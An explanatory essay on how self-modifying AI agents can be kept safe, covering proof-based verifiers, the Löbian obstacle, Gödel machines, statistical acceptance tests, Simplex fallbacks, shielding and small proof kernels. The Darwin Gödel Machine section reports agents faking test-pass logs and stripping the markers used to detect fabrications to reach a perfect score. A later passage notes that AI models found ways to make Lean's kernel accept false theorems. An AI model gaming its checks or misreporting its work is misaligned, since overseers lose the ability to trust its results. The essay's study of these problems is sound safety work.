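If the second agent must be able to act, Weaver offers only a stranger solution, which gives the agents an endless series of numbers, each smaller than the last. A countdown from an ordinary whole number always ends, so these must be nonstandard numbers. He suggests thinking of the first as some unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem as currently posed has any standard solution.

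### A fixed verifier

If the second agent may only think, it is in effect a new suggester. The old verifier stays in place, and the designers' belief in T, which they hold from outside the system, covers all later decisions. The agent does not have to prove that T is sound to keep the guarantee for each step.

For this to work, the designers have to exempt changes to the suggester from the proof requirement. In the 2014 model, a new suggester needs a proof like any other action, so the agent would run into the Löbian obstacle even if its verifier never changed. The exemption is reasonable as long as the new suggester cannot bypass the verifier.

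Even with a fixed verifier, the agent can't rely on its own future judgement. Suppose the water tank from the first example has a drain, and the suggester proposes filling the tank to 95 litres. Rain will add 10 litres after the next decision. The plan is safe if the agent opens the drain in time, but whether it does depends on proofs that its suggester hasn't found yet. To rely on opening the drain, the agent would need the same kind of lemma about its future self as it needed about a successor.

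The designers can avoid this by instead requiring a proof about what happens if the agent takes the proposed action now and follows its fallback policy from then on. The plan passes if that policy opens the drain whenever the tank holds more than 90 litres, and fails if the policy leaves everything shut. The proof only has to cover the behaviour of a simple, known program. The designers can then add, from outside T, that the agent will later depart from its fallback policy only when doing so is at least as good.

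This weaker requirement also has a flaw, as the button example shows. Waiting once and then pressing is exactly as good as pressing now. The suggester can prove this in plain ZFC, so the verifier lets the agent wait. The same proof works at every later step, and the agent never presses the button. Each proof is correct, but the designers' claim that the steps add up to a good result is false.

A deadline solves the problem, because waiting at the last permitted step is worth nothing. A score that halves with every step of delay also solves it, because waiting even once loses half the value and the verifier blocks it immediately. Goals such as "the tank never overflows" need neither, because an overflow would have to happen at some particular step, and the proof for that step rules it out.

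A fixed verifier also has lasting drawbacks. The agent cannot adopt a new axiom, even if a useful and safe action can only be proved acceptable with it. The agent also cannot repair a bug in its own verifier. People can make such changes from outside, but then they have to justify the verifier again. Fallenstein and Soares also want a model that covers more radical changes, such as an AI that spreads over many computers until no single part plays the role of the agent. It would be hard to keep a single checkpoint for all actions in such a system.

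### A replaceable verifier

An agent that is allowed to replace its verifier can still justify some changes easily. Suppose the new verifier has tidier code but accepts exactly the same proofs. The agent can prove that the two programs always agree without proving that what they accept is true. The designers' trust in the old verifier then extends to the new one. The rule for replacing the verifier must require this proof of equivalence, because a comparison of expected utilities could again require the agent to prove that what the verifier accepts is true.

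The obstacle returns when the new verifier uses a stronger theory and so would accept proofs that the old one rejects. The agent would have to prove the soundness of a theory that includes its own, which is impossible if its own theory is consistent. It can approve a verifier with a weaker theory, but repeating this makes each successor's theory weaker than the last, as in the countdown from T₇. This problem applies directly to the Gödel machine, because its proof checker can also be rewritten.

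Programmers verify real software without running into Löb's theorem. They reason about what the code does, for instance that a loop must end because a counter goes down each time. An agent could restrict itself to successors it can verify this way, and for many upgrades that would be enough. But nobody can follow the individual steps of a successor a thousand generations later, built on principles its distant ancestors did not know. To approve the first rewrite on the grounds that all later ones will also be safe, an agent has to reason about the correctness of later reasoning. The obstacle therefore matters less when more of a successor's safety comes from parts that stay the same, such as a fixed verifier.

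### Self-trust without proofs

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on self-improvement, still treats the obstacle as preventing an AI from fully certifying a successor, and proposes only approximate trust over a limited period.

Demski and colleagues study agents that do not need proofs, and cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before seeing their current observation. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

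Their simplest result is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. They assume that utility depends only on the agent's behaviour, not on its code. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled every response in advance is not trusting any later reasoning.

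They also consider an agent that chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can make its choices conflict. Suppose such an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red now, even though it would have done better to rewrite itself to press green both times. The result for this kind of agent assumes that such situations never occur, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then try narrower assumptions.

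These results show when an agent has no reason to change itself. But the suggester in a suggester-verifier agent may have found a much better successor that the agent cannot prove acceptable.

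## How does the design compare with the Gödel machine and with self-improvement by testing?

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also changes itself only after finding a proof, but it compares each rewrite with its own continued operation, including any better rewrite it might find later. A suggester-verifier agent only compares an action with what a fallback policy would do, and that policy can be very simple. The Gödel machine's comparison gives a stronger theorem but makes proofs much harder to find. The systems researchers have since built under the same name test their changes instead of proving them.

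### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it would be an improvement. The new program may overwrite any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber gives the searcher axioms about several things besides ordinary arithmetic and probability theory:

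- how each hardware instruction changes the memory
- what the memory contains at the start, including the machine's own software
- how the environment may react to the machine's outputs
- what each operation costs and which inputs count as reward
- the utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

The searcher builds its proofs with a few fixed instructions, such as "add the fifth axiom" or "apply this rule to these two lines". None of them can add an incorrect line, so the machine doesn't need a separate program to check finished proofs. A further instruction compares the last line with the target theorem, which has this form:

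u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps its present software and continues searching. Suppose the present solver alone would earn 0.40, and switching to a program R would earn 0.60, counting everything that happens afterwards. Suppose also that the searcher, if left running, would soon find a program that earns 0.75 even after the delay. Continuing is then worth 0.75, so the target theorem for R is false, and a machine with true axioms will not install R.

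This is the idea behind Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, then for any utility function that people can write down formally, a switch that passes is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. But even consistent axioms can describe the environment wrongly, and then the machine can prove a false target theorem, as the tank agent did when its axioms gave the tank twice its real capacity.

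The theorem also uses "optimal" in a relative sense, comparing a switch only with what this particular searcher would otherwise have achieved. If the searcher would never find anything else, even a small improvement can count as optimal. The theorem doesn't imply that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that a rewrite it accepts is the best possible program.

The search method is "optimal" in a similarly limited sense. It divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program twenty instructions long gets a share of about 10^-20, so the search takes on the order of 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. This factor is the same for easy and hard problems, so it doesn't count in the usual mathematical measure of efficiency. Schmidhuber expects the machine to speed up its own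 searcher, but the machine would first have to find a proof that doing so is useful.

Schmidhuber accepts that the Gödel machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and adds that humans could not make much use of them either. That seems wrong, because engineers routinely adopt changes they have tested but could not prove beneficial.

### Can the machine prove that it should change?

Fallenstein and Soares describe the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to install an identical copy of itself, which follows the same rule at the next step. The Löbian obstacle therefore applies whenever the machine considers a successor that uses the same theory. They also point out a second problem caused by this fallback.

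To prove that a rewrite is better than continuing, the machine needs an upper limit on the value of continuing. If it continues, its later actions depend on a verifier that uses the theory T. If T were inconsistent, that verifier could accept anything, including the best possible policy if the suggester happened to propose it. The machine cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove in T that T is consistent. So even if it can prove that a rewrite is worth 0.90, it can't prove that the rewrite is better than continuing, which might be worth 1.

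The Gödel machine can sometimes prove that an action is strictly better than its fallback, although Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it never can. One of Schmidhuber's examples shows this. Suppose the machine earns 1 for every step on which it presses a lever and nothing otherwise. It has 1,000 steps left but is stuck in a long set-up phase. A program that starts pressing at once earns 1,000. If the machine continues the set-up for one more step, it can earn at most 999, even if a faulty verifier then accepts the perfect policy. The machine can therefore prove that it should switch without proving anything about T. Fallenstein and Soares's objection applies only when the machine cannot put a low enough limit on the value of continuing, which is probably normal in a complicated environment.

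Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem that replaces "better" with "at least as good". This hardly helps, because if a machine cannot rule out that continuing is worth 1, it cannot prove that a value of 0.90 is at least as good. The relaxed version additionally allows only ties, such as a rewrite that provably behaves exactly like the current program.

This problem arises even if the machine only doubles the speed of its proof searcher, a change that Schmidhuber suggests may be easy to justify. If T were inconsistent, a faster searcher might find a disastrous rewrite that the slower one would not have had time to reach. To rule this out, the machine would have to trust its own later proofs.

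Changing the fallback helps much more than changing the inequality. In the tank example, leaving the valve shut gives exactly 40 litres, and we can know that without trusting a proof system. But the agent then no longer takes later discoveries into account. With the present solver as its fallback, it would install R because 0.60 is more than 0.40, even though waiting would have yielded 0.75.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

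Before he proposed the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber used tests instead of proofs in his success-story algorithm. It let a learning program modify itself and later undid the modifications that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. Recent systems again use tests, with language models suggesting the changes.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving the benefit of most changes is impossible in practice. A new testing tool, for instance, might help one language model and confuse another. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of Python code around a language model that stays fixed. The first agent could only run shell commands and edit files. Each round has four steps:

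1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

None of these steps requires the new agent to be better than its parent. A low score only makes it less likely to become a parent itself. This was useful because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a rule that rejected every drop in score would have discarded them.

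After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested one variant in which the original agent made all the changes and another that kept only the latest working version instead of an archive. Both did worse. The improvements also carried over to another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

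The Polyglot results also show how selection can inflate a score, because the top score on a small set of tasks is likely to be partly luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both.

The system also found ways to cheat. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, describes an agent that faked a log showing that tests it had never run had passed. It later treated the log as evidence that its code worked. When the researchers rewarded the system for avoiding such fabrications, some versions removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect them, and one got a perfect score this way. The researchers noticed because they had a record of every code change. Requiring proofs would not have prevented this if the theorem to be proved had been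 about the score.

### A risk budget for the whole run

A system that tests each change separately becomes more likely to accept a useless one as the number of tests grows. If it tests 40 useless changes, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead limit the chance of a mistake over the whole run, an approach they had already proposed in an October 2025 preprint.

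Their system first freezes the current version and the candidate and sets aside part of its risk budget, which the test uses up whatever the result. It then runs both versions on newly drawn test cases. It adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that share of the budget, and otherwise keeps the current version.

A system can measure the evidence for a candidate by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit and bets half of the current total on the candidate in each comparison. The money grows by half if the candidate wins and shrinks by half if it loses. If the candidate is no better on average, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A system that allows a 2.5% risk for this test can therefore adopt the candidate once the gambler has 40 units, which takes at least ten comparisons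 and happens after exactly ten if the candidate wins them all.

If the total risk budget is 5%, the first test can use 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and so on. Because these risks never add up to more than 5%, the chance that the run ever accepts a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%. This holds no matter how the suggester chooses its candidates, as long as each test is statistically valid and no candidate can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

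The guarantee concerns the scores of two frozen versions, whereas the Gödel machine compares their entire futures. Comparing frozen versions is more practical, but an accepted change could still make later improvements harder to find.

The shrinking shares also make real improvements harder to accept. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a modest improvement passes 28.7% of the time at a 5% risk level, but only 4.6% at the level left for the tenth test. With at most 512 comparisons, even the best possible test at that level would accept the improvement only 14.6% of the time.

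The experimental results for the risk budget are mixed. In one experiment, the system adjusted a numerical integration program across 2,000 runs. When it relied on a quick screening test alone, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the risk budget, none did, and the final score rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took nearly nine times as many comparisons. Thorough testing at a constant 5% level also produced no errors and took less computation. In artificial tests that varied the size of the improvements, the budget made fewer errors than constant-level testing, but almost all the errors it prevented were accepting changes with no effect. It also led to worse final results and took more computation.

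Wu and colleagues also applied the rule to an image classifier. The first candidate was right on 3,941 test draws where the current version was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the current version was right, so the system adopted it. The second candidate had looked slightly better during development, but its counts on the same test were 401 and 405, so the system rejected it. The procedure can therefore run on a real model, but two decisions are far too few to measure its error rate. Wu and colleagues treat their earlier, longer training runs as exploratory.

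### Allowing some mistakes

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) relaxes the requirement further. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably harmful. If a run accepts 100 changes and the limit is 5%, about five may be harmful on average. Wu and colleagues' risk budget would instead give at least a 95% chance that all 100 were improvements.

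This weaker requirement allows the tests to become easier to pass after successes. Using 0.5% of the budget allows a test at the 0.5% risk level at first, but at the 5% level once the system has accepted nine changes. A language model chooses which candidates get more of the budget. The bound holds regardless of its choices, because fixed rules prevent it from exceeding the budget.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on three benchmarks with two language models. When the system accepted every candidate with a higher test score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes made it worse. With TRUST, the average was 2.78%. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the methods they compared, at 24.84 percentage points.

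The guarantee has two weak points. TRUST reuses its test tasks, so candidates may become tuned to them. It corrects for this by requiring more evidence, but the theorem assumes the chosen correction is large enough. Users also set a tolerance, and losses below it don't count as harmful. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, twenty accepted losses of 0.9 points each would add up to 18 points without violating the guarantee.

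### When the test itself changes

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest 2026 result with a matched comparison, judged by performance rather than guarantees. The system improves a coding agent together with a second agent that reviews its code. On the benchmark DeepSWE, the evolved coder solved 82.1% of the tasks kept out of the search. A similar search with fixed evaluation reached 75.0%, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 68.8% at the same low reasoning effort.

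Iacob and colleagues build on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parent agents by the pooled success of all their descendants. Its choices therefore partly account for later rewrites, as the Gödel machine's do. With a fixed test and exact values for how productive each agent's line will be, the search could carry out the Gödel machine's rule. In practice, it has to estimate those values from the descendants observed so far.

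The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps each reviewer fixed for a period, then replaces it only if a new one does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. It then deletes scores that depended on the old reviewer. The mathematical guarantees apply only within each period, because the coder has a different target afterwards. A proof-based agent could replace its verifier by proving that the new one accepts exactly the same proofs. The Red Queen system tests a new reviewer only on a sample of cases, and a reviewer that judges those correctly may still misjudge the unfamiliar code that later agents write.

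## What should the agent do when no valid proof arrives?

A suggester-verifier agent's guarantee is relative to its fallback policy, so the designers need a fallback they would accept even if the suggester failed every time. A bad fallback does harm when the agent carries it out, and it also makes poor proposals easy to approve. Engineers who build flight controls and self-driving cars have long faced the same problem. They usually let a complex controller act only while a simple, verified one could still take over safely.

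### When "do nothing" is safe

Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a starting point, which suits a planner that has not acted yet. If a program designing a chemical plant cannot prove that its design is acceptable, it prints nothing, and the people waiting for it lose some time. Inaction can also suit a machine that is already running. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes an infusion pump that lets a patient request potentially lethal painkillers after surgery. Refusing a dose may leave the patient in pain, but an overdose would be far worse.

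For an aircraft in flight, "do nothing" is ambiguous. It could mean sending no new commands, which leaves the controls where they are, or switching off the engines. Sending no commands may be fine for a minute in level flight but fatal in a turn towards a mountain. Suppose this fallback would certainly cause a crash, which the designers value at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every action is then at least as good as the fallback, so just when the aircraft is in danger, the verifier would accept a valid proof for any action, including a dive.

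A fallback policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. For example, it could have an aircraft's agent stay on the ground before take-off, and fly to the nearest airport and land afterwards. The in-flight fallback only works while the aircraft has enough fuel to reach an airport, so before flying past the last airport, the agent has to consider whether its fallback will still work later.

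Researchers who work on low-impact agents face much the same choice. They want an agent to do its task without large side effects, so they penalize it for changes to the world relative to a baseline. A common baseline is inaction, but the result depends on when the inaction begins. Suppose a household robot has lit the stove under a pan. If the baseline is the robot doing nothing from now on, the pan burns in the baseline too, so the robot incurs no penalty for letting it burn. If the baseline is the robot never having acted, the stove would be cold, so a burnt pan counts as a side effect. But if the robot has put out a kitchen fire that someone else started, the kitchen burns in this second baseline, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to let it burn after all. A suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is "do nothing" uses the first baseline, since it compares each action with doing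 nothing now.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha published the idea behind the Simplex architecture in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

Sha introduces the principle with a sorting example. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and BubbleSort, which is slow but verifiable. The system runs the fast program first, with a timer. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any items, then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or its answer is wrong, BubbleSort sorts the list instead.

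This works because anyone can check whether a list is in order. But it may be impossible to tell whether a command to an aircraft's rudder is the right one. Sha's easier check is whether the simple controller could still stabilise the aircraft after the command. If it could, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. Unlike the target theorem, this check does not compare the command with the default.

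The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal controller is complex and optimises the flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable. The drawback is that the normal controller may not use a manoeuvre that the older control laws couldn't recover from, even if it could handle the manoeuvre itself.

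### Why the system stays safe

The argument for Simplex depends on a set of states from which the fallback controller can always keep the system safe. Call a set R of states recoverable for a given fallback controller if it meets two conditions:

- No state in R is an accident.
- From any state in R, one step of the fallback controller causes no accident and ends in R again, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model.

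The agent accepts a proposed action only if the action cannot cause an accident before the next decision and every state it could lead to is in R. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts.

If the system starts in R, it never has an accident. The proof is by induction on the number of decisions. The system is in R at the start. Suppose it is still in R after n decisions. If the rule accepts the next proposal, the system reaches another state in R without an accident, because the rule accepts only proposals that ensure this. If the rule rejects the proposal, the fallback controller acts, and the second condition guarantees the same result. Either way, the system is in R after n + 1 decisions.

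This argument, like the guarantee for a single decision, needs no assumptions about the suggester. It also covers the whole run without requiring the agent to trust its own future reasoning, because the system stays safe even if every later proof search fails.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) assumes a set of this kind for self-driving cars. Its safety theorem establishes only that each chosen action meets the safety constraints at that moment. The paper assumes that the fallback action leads back into the set, but doesn't state this for actions proposed by the learned driving system. The theorem would cover a whole journey only if the constraints required those actions to lead back into the set too.

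### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle and its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400 / 10 = 40 m. The recoverable set is therefore every state in which the gap to the obstacle, in metres, is at least the speed squared divided by 10.

The car makes a decision every 0.5 seconds. If it keeps its speed until the next decision, it covers 10 m and then needs another 40 m to stop, so the verifier can accept "keep speed" only if the gap is at least 50 m. At 49 m, the car would have 39 m left at the next decision and would hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s despite full braking. The verifier can accept a proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the gap is at least 54.35 m, because the car would cover 10.25 m before the next decision and then need 44.1 m to stop from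 21 m/s.

Braking also keeps the car in the set. If the gap is exactly 40 m, the car travels 9.375 m during half a second of braking and slows to 17.5 m/s. The remaining gap is 30.625 m, which is exactly the stopping distance at the new speed.

The proof has to cover the whole stop, because a verifier that only checked for a collision before the next decision would accept "keep speed" with a gap of 11 m, when no amount of braking could prevent a collision.

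Better brakes enlarge the recoverable set. At 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop, and the verifier accepts "keep speed" at distances of 35 m or more. Improving the fallback gives the suggester more freedom, even if the car never uses the fallback. On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop, and the verifier accepts "keep speed" only at 90 m or more. If the designers use the wet-road figure all year, the verifier will reject many safe proposals on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this waste by computing the safe region during operation, for the current context. In this example, whatever reports that the road is dry would then become part of the trusted base.

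### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, so it will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues place a program called a shield between the learner and its environment. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

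Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance by treating safety as a game. The environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of a simplified model, and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if the system ever becomes unsafe. The shield allows an action only if the controller could still win afterwards, whatever the environment does within those limits.

Their example is a hot-water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because opening it at 94 could add 6 litres in three seconds and bring the level to 100. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres, because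 closing it at 3 could empty the tank in the three seconds before it may open again. Between these limits, the learner is largely free to look for the cheapest way to heat the water.

A shield can permit more than a Simplex system with one fixed fallback controller. A car too close to an obstacle to stop might still be able to steer into an empty lane. A recoverable set based on braking excludes that state, but a shield whose model includes steering can allow it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. One drawback is that the game can be large. Even the simplified water tank produces one with 602 states. The guarantee also no longer holds if the real system behaves in ways the model doesn't allow. If 3 litres a second could flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level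 to 102.

These shields reject any action that might make disaster unavoidable, however unlikely the disaster is. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study what happens if the designers tolerate some risk. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right corridor, and each corridor has a shortcut that is certain to destroy it. The designers accept a 50% risk. A robot that would take only one of the shortcuts is within this limit, but one that would take both is certain to be destroyed. When a robot in the left corridor tries to take the shortcut, the shield cannot tell whether the robot would also have taken the one on the right.

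Heck and colleagues use a case like this to prove that, in general, no shield can both enforce such a limit and never interfere with a robot that already stays within it. A shield based on the best-case risk in the other corridor sometimes lets the robot exceed the limit, while one based on the worst case blocks harmless choices. In their experiments, the worst-case shield allowed no more than an ordinary zero-risk shield. A verifier could avoid this problem by requiring the suggester to submit and follow a complete plan for both corridors, since it could then add up the risks.

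### How often the fallback takes over

Bansal and colleagues measured the downside of a cautious fallback in a driving simulator. They started from Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a learned system drives the car and a simple laser-based detector brings it to a full stop if the learned system misses a dangerous obstacle. In their new design, the detector's software also uses the learned system's estimate of lane positions. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car only eases off the accelerator.

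To make the learned system miss the obstacle, they replayed commands it had given on an empty road. Each design made ten runs with an obstacle in the car's own lane and ten with an obstacle close by in the next lane:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | collided every time | 10 of 10 finished, in 10.53 s on average |
| Perception Simplex | no collisions, none finished | 1 of 10 finished, in 15.30 s |
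| New design | no collisions, none finished | 7 of 10 finished, in 15.14 s on average |

Perception Simplex stopped the car unnecessarily in nine of the ten runs with the obstacle in the next lane. When it also used lane information, it did so in three. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving, because the researchers caused a fault in every run and none of the obstacles moved.

Bansal and colleagues say the new design keeps the safety guarantee of the old one. That is true if the lane estimate is right. If the learned system misses an obstacle in the car's lane and also places it in the next lane, the new design may only ease off the accelerator where the old one would have braked. Their formulas give the added risk. Suppose a missed obstacle always causes a failure if nothing intervenes, a lane error by itself causes a failure 10% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety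 software half the time. When both faults occur, the old design fails 10% of the time and the new one 55%. The new design improved its completion rate by adding the lane detector to the trusted base.

### Deadlines and unfinished tasks

A proof search needs a deadline that leaves the fallback enough time to work. At 20 m/s with a gap of 60 m, the car can hold its speed for one more second before it must brake, and both the search and the check must finish within that second. At 10 m/s, the stopping distance is 10 m, so the same gap allows five seconds. An agent that needs time to think can therefore gain time by slowing down early.

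The proof also has to describe the state in which the action will begin. If the verifier accepts "keep speed" at 60 m, the suggester can spend the next half second on a proof for the decision at 50 m. If that proof arrives late, the car has already started to brake, so the proof no longer describes the car's state.

A missed deadline need not end the task. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller can take over again once the system is safe and stable. But if a tree blocks the road, no proof that it's safe to drive forward will ever arrive, and the car will stay stopped. The induction proof rules out accidents, but it doesn't show that the car will get anywhere. Here the task stays undone because there is no proof, whereas the agent in the procrastination paradox left its button unpressed even though it had a valid proof at every step.

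Designers can reduce this problem by considering more than one proposal before the fallback takes over. Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Bansal and colleagues send the violated constraint back to the planner and allow one new proposal. They tested this in a second simulator with an obstacle in the car's lane, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the safety software would brake.

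A fallback that can do the essential work itself is better still. BubbleSort finishes the sorting, and the 777's secondary controller can keep the aircraft flying. Sha points out that replacing BubbleSort with a faster verified program would raise the system's minimum performance. For a self-driving car, the equivalent might be a controller that follows a slow but verified route around the obstacle, which is much harder to build than one that brakes.

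### Acting when the action can be undone

Unlike a car, a software agent can often fall back on restoring an earlier version of what it changed. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a language-model agent act without review if the system can undo the action or a person has limited the action's reach in advance. Before the agent changes a file, the system saves the old contents. A formal proof shows that restoring the file gives back the same bytes, provided the storage returns what it saved. But nothing can undo a message that has already reached another computer.

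A state can be recoverable even if the agent can't undo the action that led to it. A car cannot take back the ten metres it has just driven, but it may still be able to stop in time. Undoing an action protects people only if somebody notices the mistake before it does harm. For example, an agent can restore a deleted patient record, but that doesn't help a doctor who needed it a minute earlier.

Eisenach and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction on 37 computer tasks, with three attempts at each. An agent limited to tools that needed no review solved 27.0% of the tasks, while the same model solved 41.7% when it had access to a command line and no review.

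They also had a second model review each command. If the two models still disagree at the end and no person is present, the system rejects the command by default, and it treats a missing verdict as unsafe. Such disagreements arose for 2.4% of the reviewed commands. With this default, the agent solved 43.2% of the tasks, not significantly different from 41.7%, but it needed about twice as many model calls. Rejection probably did so little harm because the agent could try another command, whereas a car that brakes for an obstacle may have no other way forward. The reviewer also gave only an opinion, and a rule that required a formal proof for each command would probably reject far more of them.

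## How small and how reliable can a proof checker be?

The kernel of a theorem prover, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, can fit in about 400 lines of code. Such kernels contain errors, but accidental ones have rarely invalidated anyone's results. Kernels are less reliable when someone deliberately looks for errors. In 2026, people and AI models searching for weaknesses in Lean found several ways to make its kernel accept false theorems. For a suggester-verifier agent, the record under deliberate search matters more than the record of accidental errors, because the suggester may be good at finding such weaknesses.

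### Theorems that only the kernel can create

Amin traces the division between an untrusted front end and a small trusted checker to LCF, a theorem prover that Robin Milner and his collaborators built in the early 1970s. In LCF, "theorem" is a data type, like "integer" or "text", but only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, each by applying one axiom or one rule of inference.

Here is such a kernel for the small theory of addition that proves 1 + 1 = 2. The code is in OCaml, a descendant of the language ML, which Milner's group designed for LCF:

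```
type num = Zero | S of num | Add of num * num

module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val add_zero : num -> thm
  val add_succ : num -> num -> thm
  val succ : thm -> thm
  val trans : thm -> thm -> thm
  val sides : thm -> num * num
end = struct
  type thm = Eq of num * num
  let add_zero x = Eq (Add (x, Zero), x)
  let add_succ x y = Eq (Add (x, S y), S (Add (x, y)))
  let succ (Eq (a, b)) = Eq (S a, S b)
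  let trans (Eq (a, b)) (Eq (c, d)) =
    if b = c then Eq (a, d) else failwith "no match"
  let sides (Eq (a, b)) = (a, b)
end
```

The lines between `sig` and the first `end` list everything that other code may use. They name the type `thm` but hide how the kernel builds it. The functions `add_zero` and `add_succ` are the two axioms. `succ` puts an S in front of both sides of an equation, `trans` joins a = b and b = d into a = d, and `sides` only reads a theorem. Outside the kernel, two lines prove that 1 + 1 = 2:

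```
let one = S Zero
let result = Kernel.(trans (add_succ one Zero) (succ (add_zero one)))
```

Suppose a faulty search program tries to produce the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. It cannot construct the theorem directly, because the compiler rejects any use of `Eq` outside the kernel. If it tries to join 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 0 = 0, `trans` stops with an error because 1 and 0 + 0 are different expressions. However long or faulty the search program is, it can make theorems only with the kernel's functions. Since the axioms are true and the rules derive only true equations from true equations, every theorem it obtains is true.

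If the kernel had lacked the test `b = c`, the same attempt would have returned 1 + 0 = 0 as a theorem, so a single missing test can make the prover worthless.

### Proofs that another program can check

An LCF prover checks each step as it happens and then discards it, but a prover can instead keep the proof. Harrison describes the de Bruijn criterion, named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, which a prover meets if it can output a proof that a much simpler program can check. He points out that LCF provers come close to meeting it, since it is easy to make their kernels record every step.

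With the LCF design, users have to trust both the kernel and the programming language that stops other code from creating values of the theorem type. The search runs in the same program as the kernel, so a compiler fault could let the search code create a theorem that the kernel never checked. With a stored proof, the search can run on a different computer, and users only need to trust the checker, the code that reads the proof file, and whatever the checker runs on. They can also give the same file to a second checker years later. But somebody has to store the proofs, which can be very long.

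Lean builds a complete proof and passes it to its kernel, which normally runs in the same process. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats everything in Lean except the kernel as untrusted. This untrusted code comes to millions of lines and includes the proof-search commands, the code that fills in details the user left out, and Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

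HOL Light, the prover with the 400-line kernel, follows the LCF design. Harrison lists its ten rules of inference, three mathematical axioms and two rules for introducing definitions. The logic starts with little more than equality, and even "and" and "for all" are defined in terms of it. Isabelle, another widely used prover, also relies on a protected theorem type.

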